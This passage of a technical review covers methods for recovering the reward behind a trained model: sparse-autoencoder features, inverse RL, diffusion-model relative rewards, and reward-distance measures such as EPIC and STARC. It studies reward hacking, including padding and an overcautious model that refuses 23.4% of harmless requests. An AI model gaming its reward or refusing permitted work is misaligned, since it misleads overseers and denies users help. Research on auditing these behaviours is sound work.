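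$$\hat R \approx \sum_i (w\cdot d_i)\,f_i + \text{a constant},$$

where each term is one feature's contribution to the score. The autoencoder can't rebuild $h$ perfectly, so its training includes an extra penalty for errors that would change the score.

To find the features behind reward hacking, the method starts from answers already labelled as hacked, meaning that they score well for bad reasons such as padding. It compares each feature's average contribution on these answers with its average on ordinary ones, and flags the feature if the hacked average is more than two standard deviations higher. Suppose a feature usually contributes 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but contributes 0.9 on hacked answers. The method flags it because 0.9 is three standard deviations above its usual contribution. The method would not flag a helpfulness feature that rises from 1.4 to 1.5 on hacked answers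 with a standard deviation of 0.5, because the increase is only 0.2 standard deviations.

For a model with a bias towards length, the method flagged 22 features. GPT-4o summarised the passages that most activated each feature, and the summaries fell into four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. For an overcautious model, the method flagged 19 features for refusal phrases, hedging and appeals to safety. Across three kinds of hacking, the flagged features' total contribution was higher for a hacked answer than for a normal one 86% to 91% of the time. The corresponding figures were 68% to 72% for the reward that the models had trained on and 58% to 79% for simple rules such as measuring length.

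The method relies on labelled examples to find these patterns, so Beigi and colleagues overstate when they write that it does so without being told what to look for. GPT-4o was also given passages only from the hacked answers, so it could easily label a feature "verbosity" when the feature responds to any long answer. Beigi and colleagues do acknowledge the main limitation, that the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples and therefore some idea of what hacking looks like. An auditor who suspects nothing in particular can still list the features that contribute most to the reward, but has to judge which are legitimate.

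Retraining gives better evidence that the features matter. Beigi and colleagues trained the overcautious model further on a reward that subtracted the flagged contributions. It then refused 8.2% of harmless requests, down from 23.4%, while its refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. With the best existing remedy they tried, it refused 14.5% of harmless requests. The comparison somewhat favours their method, since general remedies such as a stronger KL penalty don't use labelled examples of hacking. The retraining also shows that the features are useful for changing the model, which is easier to establish than whether the original reward model relied on them.

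### Choosing prompts, features and sample sizes

The prompts should be ones to which the two models respond differently. Patel and colleagues generated their pairs from prompts that a toxicity scorer had rated above 0.5. They also varied the share of pairs in which only the reference model's output was toxic. As this share rose, the recovered rewards came closer to the training reward. When it was very low, failure-aware IRL did no better than the ordinary methods, and sometimes slightly worse.

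Selecting prompts is much safer than selecting outputs, which biases the comparisons, as it did for the rude completion B. Each prompt has its own unknown constant, so dropping some prompts doesn't bias the comparisons within the others. But narrow prompts limit what the fit can reveal. A reward fitted to provocative prompts, for example, won't show whether training also encouraged flattery. An auditor without a specific suspicion could start with a broad sample of prompts, find the topics where the models differ most, and then collect fresh outputs on those topics for the fit. Both models also need the same length limit and sampling settings, because otherwise the fitted reward will reflect differences in those settings.

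The features determine what the auditor can find. Joselowitz and colleagues argue for a linear reward on the grounds that each feature has a clear meaning. That would be true of features such as sentiment or the presence of slurs, but they used numbers from a language model's internal representation, and a reader can't interpret a weight on the 37th of these. Named features give readable weights, as in PARED's eight-feature reward, but they can mislead when the list is incomplete. If training rewarded detail and the list includes length but not detail, the fitted reward will attribute the effect to length. A language model's representation omits less, but interpreting it requires something like a sparse autoencoder. Sapora and colleagues write rewards as code, which is another readable option.

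A reasonable compromise is to fit two rewards to the same samples, one using named features and the other using a learned representation. If the second is much better at picking out the trained model's answers on new prompts, the set of named features is incomplete.

The number of samples needed depends on how rare the behaviour is. Beigi and colleagues found little improvement beyond 50,000 pairs, four reference answers per prompt, or a reward network of about 100 million parameters. If training removed a habit that the reference model shows once in 1,000 answers, 50,000 prompts with four reference answers each give the auditor about 200 examples of it, while 5,000 prompts give only about 20. If training introduced a habit at the same rate, 50,000 prompts give only about 50 examples, however many reference answers there are, because each prompt has just one answer from the trained model.

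Adding the wrong kind of data can make the recovered reward worse. In the adjective demonstration by Joselowitz and colleagues, adding toxic examples to a fixed set of non-toxic ones improved the reward, but adding non-toxic examples to a fixed set of toxic ones worsened its precision and ranking. They suggest that the extra non-toxic examples were too similar to add much and may have blurred the distinction between toxic and non-toxic examples.

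An auditor also needs to know what accuracy to expect. If the two models often give the same answers, even a perfect reward can't always separate one model's answers from the other's. With the three completions and one answer from each model, the correct reward scores the trained model's answer higher only 61.5% of the time, counting ties as half. In that case, an accuracy of 60% on new pairs would be excellent, and 85% would suggest that the reward was relying on a clue such as formatting, or that someone had sorted the outputs.

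The auditor should repeat the fit with different random starting points and report only the conclusions that all the good fits share. *The Alignment Auditor* goes further by inferring a probability distribution over rewards, which lets it flag prompts where the inferred reward is too uncertain to trust.

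## Extracting a reward from diffusion models

A diffusion model produces an image, or a plan for a robot, by starting from random noise and removing it gradually. Unlike a language model, it doesn't provide the probability of its finished output, so an analyst can't compare two models by subtracting their log-probabilities. But the analyst can compare how the two models would change the same noisy image, and the difference between those changes is the slope of the log-ratio of the models' probabilities.

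### How a diffusion model works

Training starts with real images, treated as long lists of numbers. For each image $x_0$, the training program draws random noise $\epsilon$ and adds it at some strength $\sigma_t$:

$$x_t = x_0 + \sigma_t\,\epsilon.$$

The image looks unchanged at the lowest noise levels and is pure static at the highest. The network receives the noisy image $x_t$ and the noise level $t$, and learns to predict the noise $\epsilon$. Many combinations of image and noise give the same $x_t$, so the best prediction is the average of $\epsilon$ over all of them.

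This average also gives the *score*, which is the gradient of the log-density of the noised images:

$$\nabla_x \log p_t(x_t) = -\frac{\mathbb{E}[\epsilon\,|\,x_t]}{\sigma_t}.$$

The score has one number per pixel. Together, these numbers give the direction in which a small change to the noisy image would increase its plausibility fastest. To generate an image, the program starts from random noise and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction the score gives, lowering the noise level each time and often adding a little fresh noise.

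A second network can steer this process. Suppose $\rho(x,t)$ estimates the log-probability that the noisy image $x$ will show a dog once denoised. By Bayes' rule, the density of noised dog pictures is proportional to $p_t(x)\,e^{\rho(x,t)}$, so their score is the original score plus $\nabla_x\rho$. Adding this gradient at every step, usually multiplied by a guidance scale, makes the model generate dog pictures. Replacing $\rho$ with a reward makes the model generate pictures with higher rewards.

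Many text-to-image models use *classifier-free guidance*, which needs no second network. They compute one score with the prompt and another without it, and the difference serves as $\nabla_x\rho$.

### Why a difference of scores is enough

An image's probability density under a diffusion model combines the probabilities of every denoising path that could have produced it. Estimating this density is slow and gives noisy results. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) avoids the problem by defining the reward over the whole path. In common samplers, each step samples from a known Gaussian, so the path's probability is easy to compute.

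Differentiating the log-ratio formula gives another way round. For a trained model with density $p$ and a reference with density $p_{\text{ref}}$,

$$\nabla_x r(x) = \beta\,\nabla_x \log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} = \beta\,\big(s(x) - s_{\text{ref}}(x)\big),$$

where $s$ and $s_{\text{ref}}$ are the two scores. The unknown constant for each prompt has disappeared because it doesn't depend on the image. One run of each network gives everything on the right except $\beta$.

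The formula describes finished images, but the networks mostly work on noisy ones. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Score Matching* that, for a model trained to the optimum under a KL penalty, the difference between its score and the reference score at noise level $t$ is instead $\nabla V_t/\beta$. Here $V_t$ is the soft value of the noisy image, which is high if the finished images it could lead to have high rewards.

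Real training can also distort the difference at some noise levels. Lee and colleagues show that many fine-tuning methods push the score towards this same target, but more strongly at some noise levels than others. DRaFT-K, for instance, applies the reward only during the last $K$ denoising steps. An analyst who found little difference between the models at earlier steps might wrongly conclude that the reward ignored the picture's overall layout, which forms early.

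### Two bell curves

Suppose a model's output is a single number. The reference model samples from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the trained model samples from one with mean 2 and the same variance. The score of a normal distribution is $-(x-\text{mean})/\text{variance}$, so the scores are $-x$ for the reference and $-(x-2)$ for the trained model. The trained score minus the reference score is 2 everywhere. With $\beta = 1$, the reward is therefore $r(x) = 2x$ plus a constant.

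Multiplying the reference density by $e^{2x}$ and rescaling gives a normal distribution with mean 2. In general, the slope of the line is the difference between the means divided by the shared variance.

Adding noise with a variance of 3 leaves both means the same and raises both variances to 4, so the difference between the scores falls to 0.5. The line is flatter because the finished number is harder to infer from a noisy one. An analyst who read the reward at this noise level would underestimate its slope by a factor of four.

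The reward line rises without limit, even though the trained model hardly ever produces a number above 5. Both the reward and the reference are needed to explain why its outputs cluster around 2. If the trained model's standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 1, the difference between the scores would be $8 - 3x$. The reward would then peak at about 2.67, while the model's most common output would still be 2.

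### The relative reward of two models

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023), in *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, turned this idea into a method. They start with a base model and an expert model, and look for a function $\rho(x,t)$ that would turn the base model into the expert if used to steer it. They call this function the *relative reward*. Neither model needs to have been trained on a reward.

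Their first theorem assumes that both models add noise in the same way and that their pushes vary smoothly. Under these assumptions, only one choice of extra push at each step steers the base model to reproduce the expert's whole process of noise removal, and it equals the expert's push minus the base model's. This choice is unique only when the whole process must match, since a different process could still end with the same distribution of images.

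The difference between the two networks' outputs is a vector at each point, but a reward must be a single number. If the networks gave the true scores, this difference would be the gradient of a function, and integrating it along any path between two images would give the same change in reward. The relative reward would then be unique up to an additive constant at each noise level.

Learned scores contain errors that can break this property. Suppose the difference between two models with two-number outputs is $(2 - 0.1y,\; 0.1x)$ at the point $(x,y)$. Integrating this difference once anticlockwise around a circle of radius 1 adds 0.63 to the reward, although the path ends where it began. No function has this gradient, because a function must return to the same value when the path returns to its starting point.

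Nuti and colleagues therefore look for the closest gradient field. In the example, this removes the swirling part $(-0.1y,\; 0.1x)$ and leaves $(2, 0)$, the gradient of $2x$. They prove that a unique closest field exists if the squared difference between the models has a finite integral over all of space. The two bell curves fail this condition because their difference is a constant 2, so its square has an infinite integral.

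The method used in practice avoids the difficulty by averaging over noisy data instead of over all of space. It trains a network $\rho_\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_t}\Big\|\nabla_x\rho_\theta(x_t,t) - \big(s_{\text{expert}}(x_t,t) - s_{\text{base}}(x_t,t)\big)\Big\|^2.$$

For the bell curves, a straight line with the right slope at each noise level brings this loss to zero. The method needs no simulator and trains no new policy. But because the loss is averaged over the data, it does not constrain the reward where there are no data.

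### Mazes and simulated robots

Nuti and colleagues first tested the method on diffusion models that plan a ball's route through a maze. Such a model removes noise from an entire sequence of positions and movements at once. For each of four mazes, the base model learned from routes between random points, and eight expert models each learned from routes to one fixed goal. The team fitted a reward for each of the 32 experts five times, with different random seeds.

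The recovered reward peaked within one cell of the expert's true goal in 78% of these 160 fits. In a smaller test, cutting the data from 10 million steps to 10,000 reduced this only to 75%. That is impressive for a method that never sees the goal, but anyone relying on a single fit would still get the location wrong about one time in five.

New agents trained from scratch on the recovered rewards earned, on average, 74% of what agents trained on the true reward earned. The figure was 82% in the open maze and 65% in the medium-sized maze with walls.

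In the second set of tests, simulated robots had to run forwards. The base model was trained on poor runs and the expert on good ones. The researchers steered the base model with the relative reward and compared this with steering by a discriminator trained to distinguish the two models' data. They then used the same rewards and discriminators to steer a better model that was not used in fitting.

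| Model and robot | No steering | Discriminator | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, HalfCheetah | 30.4 | 30.4 | 31.7 |
| Base, Hopper | 24.7 | 25.1 | 27.0 |
| Base, Walker2d | 28.2 | 28.0 | 38.4 |
| Better model, HalfCheetah | 59.4 | 70.8 | 69.3 |
| Better model, Hopper | 58.8 | 59.4 | 65.0 |
| Better model, Walker2d | 96.1 | 96.8 | 102.1 |

The relative reward is trained directly on the slopes that steering uses, rather than on labels as a discriminator is. This may be why it did better than the discriminator in five of the six rows, even though a perfect discriminator would contain the same log-ratio.

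Steering improves the base model but falls well short of turning it into the expert, as the right relative reward would in theory. On Walker2d, the steered base model scored 38.4, while the better model, which was no expert either, scored 96.1 without steering. The results also depend on the guidance scale and on when the steering stops. Hopper's score ranged from 19.7 to 25.0 across the settings the team tried, and a poor choice can make the score worse than with no steering.

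### A safer image generator

The last experiment compared Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, with a version designed to avoid offensive pictures. Nuti and colleagues generated a pair of images for each of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce such pictures, and fitted a relative reward to the steps that generated them. The reward distinguished the two versions' images with over 90% accuracy. The highest-scoring images in each batch were generally harmless, and the lowest-scoring ones were typically violent, hateful or otherwise disturbing.

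The safer model and the original have the same weights, so it would be misleading to describe the extracted reward as the safer model's preference for harmless pictures. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) made the safer version by changing the program that removes the noise. The program uses a list of 20 unwanted subjects, including violence, nudity and theft. At each step, it computes one score with no text, one for the user's prompt and one for the list, then moves the image towards the prompt and away from the list.

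There was therefore no training reward to recover. By Bayes' rule, as in the dog example, the score for the list minus the score with no text is the gradient of $\log p(\text{list}\,|\,x)$. The relative reward therefore approximately measures how poorly a picture matches the 20 listed subjects, according to Stable Diffusion's own $p(\text{list}\,|\,x)$. Changing the list would change the reward without any retraining.

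That understanding comes from web images and includes their biases. When Schramowski and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for a "body" from each of 50 countries, over 75% of the images for Japan contained nudity, compared with an average of 35%. A reward built on the same associations might score a harmless picture lower because of who it shows.

The approximation is also rough. The program acts only on the parts of the image that are moving towards something on the list, and only after a warm-up period. It also has momentum, so each push depends partly on earlier ones. Two runs that reach the same noisy image by different routes can get different pushes, which no function of the image and noise level can reproduce. The reward network in the published algorithm also doesn't receive the prompt, although the safer version's push depends on it. The fitted reward averages over all these effects.

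The 90% figure measures how well the reward identifies whether the ordinary or the safer version made an image, which is easier than judging whether the image is harmful. A harmless image from the ordinary version counts as an error if the reward scores it highly. The project that built the safer version also chose the prompts, with the aim of producing images the list forbids. On ordinary prompts, the reward might mostly detect side effects of the steering.

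Models can also be trained specifically for this kind of steering. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) fine-tunes one copy of a model on images that people preferred and another on images they rejected, then steers with the difference between the two scores. The relative reward here does come from human choices, but it describes the data used to fine-tune the two copies and is still not contained in the original model's weights.

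### Reading a soft Q-function from a robot's policy

The relative reward requires two models. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only one, a policy that imitates expert demonstrations of tasks such as hanging up a tool. Given the current state $s$, the policy starts from a random action $a$ and removes noise until it has a movement for the robot arm.

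They assume that the expert followed the maximum-entropy policy, so the probability of an action is proportional to $\exp(Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha)$. Taking the log and differentiating with respect to the action gives

$$\nabla_a Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = \alpha\,\nabla_a\log\pi(a|s).$$

A diffusion policy learns the gradient on the right. To ensure that what it learns is the gradient of a scalar function, Ji and colleagues' system, EnergyFlow, uses a network that outputs a single number $E(s,a)$, called the energy, and computes the score as $-\nabla_a E$. Training then works as for any diffusion policy. After training, $-\alpha E$ is the soft Q-function plus an unknown term that depends only on the state.

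The unknown term arises because the gradient only determines how actions compare within one state. Suppose the soft Q-value is $-(a-3)^2$ in one state and $100-(a-3)^2$ in another. In both states, the gradient is $-2(a-3)$ and the expert behaves identically. Even a perfectly known gradient shows only that 3 is the best action, not that the second state is worth 100 more. The mazes didn't have this problem because the gradient covered positions as well as movements.

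Ji and colleagues also bound the effect of errors in the learned score. If the score is off by at most $\eta$ everywhere, the estimated energy difference between two actions in the same state is off by at most $\eta$ times the distance between them. For example, with $\eta = 0.1$ and two actions a distance of 2 apart, the estimate is within 0.2 of the true difference.

They describe the condition on $\eta$ as mild, but that seems too generous. Suppose an expert avoids an obstacle by steering left, at around $-5$, or right, at around $5$, with a standard deviation of 1 each time. If the expert goes left 90% of the time, the energies of the two best actions should differ by $\log 9 \approx 2.2$. But close to either action, the score is practically the same as for an expert who goes left half the time. The two experts' scores differ only around the point where the score switches from pointing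 left to pointing right, which is at 0 for the even split and 0.22 for the 90% split. That region is about five standard deviations from either cluster, so there are almost no demonstrations from which to learn the difference. A score error of 0.22 throughout would make the bound useless for deciding which side the expert prefers.

At higher noise levels the two clusters overlap, so the policy can still learn to go left 90% of the time. But EnergyFlow extracts its reward at almost zero noise, where the gap between the clusters is widest.

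EnergyFlow did slightly better at imitation than an ordinary diffusion policy, with average success rates of 93.8% against 91.2% on one set of simulated tasks and 92.5% against 90.7% on another. Ji and colleagues attribute part of its robustness to the energy network, and prove a bound on its complexity that doesn't explicitly include the number of action dimensions. However, the bound does include a measure of how fast the network's features change, which can itself grow with that number.

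Training new agents with the negative energy $-E$ as the reward was harder, and learning stalled early. The offsets can cause this. If a state has a large positive offset, an agent can collect it repeatedly by staying there, which can change which policy is best. The offset would be harmless only if it made the reward equal to $\alpha\log\pi$, which potential shaping can produce from the true reward.

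Ji and colleagues therefore subtract the average energy of 16 random actions in each state. On two simulated tasks, agents trained on the result did almost as well as agents trained on a detailed handwritten reward. The success rate on one task was 95.3%.

They explain the success by saying that the corrected reward depends on transitions between states, but their formula contains only the current state and action. The correction also rewards agents mainly for reaching states where the expert was precise. If the expert's actions have a standard deviation of 1 in one state and 0.1 in another, the best action has a reward of 0.5 in the first and about 50 in the second. With $\log\pi$ as the reward, the two would differ by only 2.3. In manipulation tasks, the moments when the expert was precise may well be the ones that matter, such as closing a gripper, but this reward doesn't show that the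 expert valued them a hundred times more.

### From values to a reward

A soft Q-function includes future rewards, so it is not the reward for a single step. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the step reward from the soft Q-function. Most IRL methods alternate between adjusting a reward and training a policy on it, but this method trains each part once, in three stages.

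The first stage fits a network $\hat Q$ whose gradient with respect to the action matches the diffusion policy's score minus the score of a chosen reference policy. An extra loss term penalises $\hat Q$ unless its value at the expert's action exceeds its value at slightly altered versions of that action by a set margin. The soft value $\hat V(s)$ is the number that makes the average of $\exp\big((\hat Q(s,a) - \hat V(s))/\alpha\big)$ over the reference policy's actions equal to 1.

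The second stage estimates the missing term $b(s)$ for each state. The third calculates the reward from the corrected values:

$$r(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) + b(s) - \gamma\big(\hat V(s') + b(s')\big).$$

The demonstrations can't determine $b$, because changing it adds the potential-shaping term $b(s) - \gamma\,b(s')$ to the reward. Chen and colleagues choose the $b$ that keeps the rewards on the recorded steps small, and they require the value to be zero once the task is over. The requirement about endings comes from the task, but the preference for small rewards is the analyst's choice, as it is in Ng and Russell's work.

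Removing $b$ made the results worse on every task. Shaping with a potential that is zero at the end of an episode can't change the optimal policy, so the decline must come from mishandling how episodes end or from the practical difficulty of fitting and learning from a badly shaped reward. The decline doesn't show that the chosen $b$ is the true one.

Across six tasks, the recovered rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true rewards and an average rank correlation of 0.85. The best averages among eight other methods were 0.69 and 0.76. The new method was two to three times as fast as the fastest alternative, including the time to train the diffusion policy. On the smallest maze, it took 26 minutes, compared with 83.

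The correlations look less reassuring beside the behaviour of agents trained on these rewards.

| Maze | Correlation with true reward | Rank correlation | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.83 | 0.91 | 98% |
| Medium | 0.76 | 0.82 | 39% |
| Large | 0.84 | 0.87 | 31% |

The large maze has the highest ordinary correlation and the lowest success rate. A few wrong rewards at critical points can mislead an agent on a long route while barely affecting a correlation over thousands of steps. Training on the reward may also be harder in a large maze.

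Performance also depends on the settings. Halving the margin in the first stage cut the success rate in the small maze from 98% to 57%, and doubling it cut the rate to 61%. The demonstrations don't determine the margin. Using eight times as much noise when matching the scores reduced the rate to 68%, because the score of a very noisy action carries little information about the expert's choice between clean ones.

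The reference policy matters here for the same reason it did with the three completions. In tests on other simulated robots, Chen and colleagues replaced a uniform reference with one that had a preferred action in each state. Agents trained on the new reward scored lower on a swimming task (208 instead of 285) but higher on a hopping task (3,868 instead of 3,414). Chen and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrations alone can't separate an unknown reference from the reward. They don't prove a bound on how errors in the learned score carry through the three stages, and their result about the missing term assumes a perfectly learned score and an exactly soft-optimal expert.

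### Inverse reinforcement learning for better sampling

*Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bourdrez, Vérine and Cappé, 2026) applies IRL to diffusion models for a different purpose, to improve the program that removes the noise. Someone has to choose the program's settings, such as the guidance scale and how much fresh noise to add at each step, and testing every combination can take more computation than training the model.

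The method treats the noisy image and its noise level as a state, and the choice of setting as an action. The "expert" is the set of real images with noise added at each level. A small policy network learns to choose settings so that the images passing through the sampler resemble these expert images, while the diffusion model stays frozen. A discriminator supplies the learning signal, and the method never fits a reward function.

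On one standard dataset of small images, a single training run used up to 18 times less computation than a full search, and using the policy added 16% to the computation for each image. Image quality was usually close to that achieved with hand-tuned settings. On another dataset, combining two learned policies improved a common measure of distance from real images, lowering it from 1.98 to 1.75.

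This procedure does not explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because it tries to match a collection of images rather than the behaviour of an agent that has goals and makes choices. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Diffusion Models with Energy-Based Models* (2024), which Bourdrez and colleagues cite as related work, does learn a reward, but uses it to guide sampling. A search for research on the reward behind a diffusion model will turn up both papers under the same name as Nuti and colleagues' work, although they address a different question.

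Two services could run identical weights with different samplers and produce noticeably different pictures. Comparing the networks' scores for the same prompt would show no difference, so the relative reward would be flat. Comparing the steps the two samplers take, as Nuti and colleagues did for Stable Diffusion, would give a reward that reflects the sampler settings. An auditor therefore has to record the model, the sampler and its settings, and check whether the weights differ before attributing a recovered reward to training.

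## Testing a recovered reward

Joselowitz and colleagues' experiments with poor RLHF showed that an extraction method returns a reward even when training left almost none to find. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tries to make checking part of the recovery by inferring a range of plausible rewards and testing them in stages. Its results indicate what each kind of test can establish.

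### A distribution over rewards

Bou and colleagues use a linear reward, $R(o) = \theta\cdot\phi(o)$, where the features $\phi(o)$ are a language model's internal representation of a text $o$, averaged over the text. They rescale each feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training data. Before fitting the reward to data, they assume that each weight in $\theta$ comes from the same normal distribution centred on zero, called the *prior*.

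The data are pairs of outputs for the same prompt, with $o^+$ from the trained model and $o^-$ from the baseline. Given the weights, the probability of preferring $o^+$ is

$$\sigma\big(\alpha\,\theta\cdot(\phi(o^+)-\phi(o^-))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed number. Multiplying the prior by these probabilities for all the pairs and rescaling gives the *posterior*, a distribution over the weights that remain plausible. It has no simple formula, so the method approximates it with an independent normal distribution for each weight.

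The first stage of the audit fits this posterior. The second examines the posterior's uncertainty by dividing the pairs into five rounds, using each round's posterior as the next round's prior, and tracking the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, which falls as the region of plausible weights shrinks. It also measures the uncertainty in the reward for individual texts. The third stage retrains the baseline on the mean of the final posterior and compares it with a baseline trained on the true reward.

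The main experiments used Pythia, SmolLM and Llama models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. Bou and colleagues trained them against a public toxicity classifier to write continuations of about 20 tokens for RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,000 text openings. Before training, 12% to 26% of continuations of high-risk prompts were toxic, and this fell to 2% or less for most models after training. A second set of experiments used Anthropic's public helpfulness data and an existing helpfulness reward model.

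### Predicting held-out choices

The easiest test is to measure how often the recovered reward scores the trained model's output higher than the other output in pairs that were not used in the fit. The table gives this accuracy for the two Llama models. It also shows how well the reward separates individual good texts from bad ones, measured by the chance that a good text scores higher than a bad one.

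| Task and model | Trained model's output scored higher | Good text outscores bad text |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, 1B | 75.2% | 83% |
| Toxicity, 8B | 77.3% | 92% |
| Helpfulness, 1B | 72.5% | 70% |
| Helpfulness, 8B | 72.9% | 70% |

The helpfulness accuracy of about 73% is how often the reward scores the trained model's answer higher, whether or not that answer is more helpful. Even a perfect reward can fall well short of 100%, as the example with three completions showed. An analyst who has both models can find the highest achievable accuracy by measuring how often the output with the higher log-ratio in each pair is the trained model's.

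Bou and colleagues also describe the predicted probabilities as well calibrated, but their reported Brier scores are too low for their reported accuracies. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. A wrong prediction gives the actual outcome a probability below 50%, so its squared gap is at least 0.25. On the toxicity task, the 1B model's reward was wrong on 24.8% of pairs, so its Brier score can't be below 0.062, but the reported score is 0.053. On the helpfulness task, the minimum is 0.069 and the reported score is 0.051. The accuracies and Brier scores must therefore describe different sets of predictions, and it's unclear how well calibrated either set is.

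A reward that is accurate on average can still be dangerous to optimise. Suppose the reference policy gives a bad completion a probability of one in 10,000, and the recovered reward overrates it by 10 but scores every other completion correctly at 0. The average error over the reference policy's outputs is only 0.001, and a test on 1,000 samples would probably not include the bad completion. But with $\beta = 1$, retraining multiplies the odds of that completion by $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$, so it makes up 69% of the new model's answers.

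Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. A reward model can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy that does far worse than the best one, mainly because optimisation changes which outputs the policy produces. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, likewise concludes that held-out accuracy on pairs does not guarantee good results. One response is to give more weight to the mistakes that do the most harm in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tests accuracy measures that do this. They usually predict a model's performance after RLHF better than ordinary accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak.

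### Measuring the distance to a known reward

When the training reward is on record, the analyst can compare the recovered reward with it directly. An auditor who lacks that record can at least train a similar model on a known reward and check whether the method recovers it. Either comparison should ignore differences that don't affect behaviour, such as scale and potential shaping.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance that does this, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first converts each reward to a standard form:

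$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and actions drawn independently from distributions that the analyst chooses. If shaping raises the potential of $s$, it lowers $R(s,a,s')$ and the average of $R(s,A,S')$ by the same amount, so the change cancels. The term for $s'$ works in a similar way. The distance is then

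$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of steps. It is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

The standard form is much simpler for complete answers to a prompt. Nothing earns a reward after the answer, so the term for $s'$ is zero, and the last term is the same for every answer. This leaves the answer's reward minus the average reward for that prompt. Leaving out this subtraction can hide a complete failure, as in this invented example.

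| Prompt | Answer | Training reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking locks | Refuses | 2 | 0 |
| Picking locks | Complies | 0 | 2 |
| Drug doses | Refuses | 12 | 10 |
| Drug doses | Complies | 10 | 12 |

The recovered reward scores the wrong answer higher than the right one for both prompts, yet its correlation with the training reward over the four rows is 0.92. Subtracting each prompt's average from both rewards changes the correlation to −1 and increases the distance between them from 0.20 to 1.

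Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances with stronger guarantees. A STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distance removes potential shaping and any movement of reward between an action's random results, divides each reward by its size, and measures the distance between what is left. One way to do the first step is to choose any fixed policy $\pi$ and calculate

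$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big],$$

where $V^\pi$ is the value of each state under $\pi$. For complete answers, this again subtracts the prompt's average.

A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also prove that it gives upper and lower bounds on the worst loss from using the wrong reward. If someone switches to a policy that the recovered reward rates at least as highly as the old one, the loss of true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. Some such switch always loses at least a smaller constant times the distance. EPIC has no such lower bound, and its upper bound depends on the raw size of the reward, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies hardly differ. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards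 in small random environments, the correlation with the actual loss was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC.

Another drawback of EPIC for token-level rewards is that it draws the next state independently of the current one, so a reward network would have to score a jump from one half-written answer to an unrelated one. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC therefore evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate.

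Estimating a distance from samples adds error too. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of it, when the true distance is 0. The estimates for a random reward and for the negative of the original were 1.38 and 1.71, so the ranking was correct despite the errors in the estimates. An analyst can check for this error by also estimating the distance between the training reward and a shaped copy of it.

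A comparison labelled "STARC" may not remove all the harmless differences between rewards. Patel and colleagues subtract one average for the whole dataset instead of one for each prompt, so their figures partly depend on constants that the model's behaviour can't reveal. Their distance can also be as large as 2, so their results of 0.63 to 0.85 correspond to about 0.31 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1.

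The result of comparing two rewards depends on the samples as well as the formula. Gleave and colleagues designed a "Mirage" reward for a maze that matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, which it rates above the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when measured on an expert's routes, but 0.397 on a mixture of expert and random movement. Testing only on text from the trained model is like measuring only on the expert's routes, so an analyst should also include text from the baseline and deliberately strange answers.

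### Retraining a model on the reward

Retraining a model on the recovered reward shows how the model behaves when it optimises that reward, but good behaviour doesn't prove that the reward is right. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on this reward goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state. Bad behaviour doesn't prove that the reward is wrong either, because the training may have failed.

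The success of a policy trained alongside a reward is particularly weak evidence that the reward is right. In maze experiments, Gleave and colleagues tested two versions of an IRL method that trains a reward and a policy together. The policies had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as the −5.2 from training on the true reward, but new agents trained from scratch on the two learned rewards got −27.3 and −30.7. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found a similar problem with a reward for a running robot learned from simulated preferences. When the original agent trained for longer between rounds of comparisons, it performed better, but new agents trained on the final reward performed worse. They suggest that nearly all the comparisons then came from good runs, so the reward contained little information about how to get from bad behaviour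 to good.

Retraining a language model usually starts from the baseline, which already writes fluently, rather than from scratch, and a KL penalty keeps the model close to that baseline. This makes the test much easier to pass. If the baseline writes a completion once in a billion samples and the recovered reward overrates it by $10\beta$, the retrained model would still write it only about once in 45,000. If the reward underrated the completion instead, retraining would make it even rarer, and nobody would notice the error.

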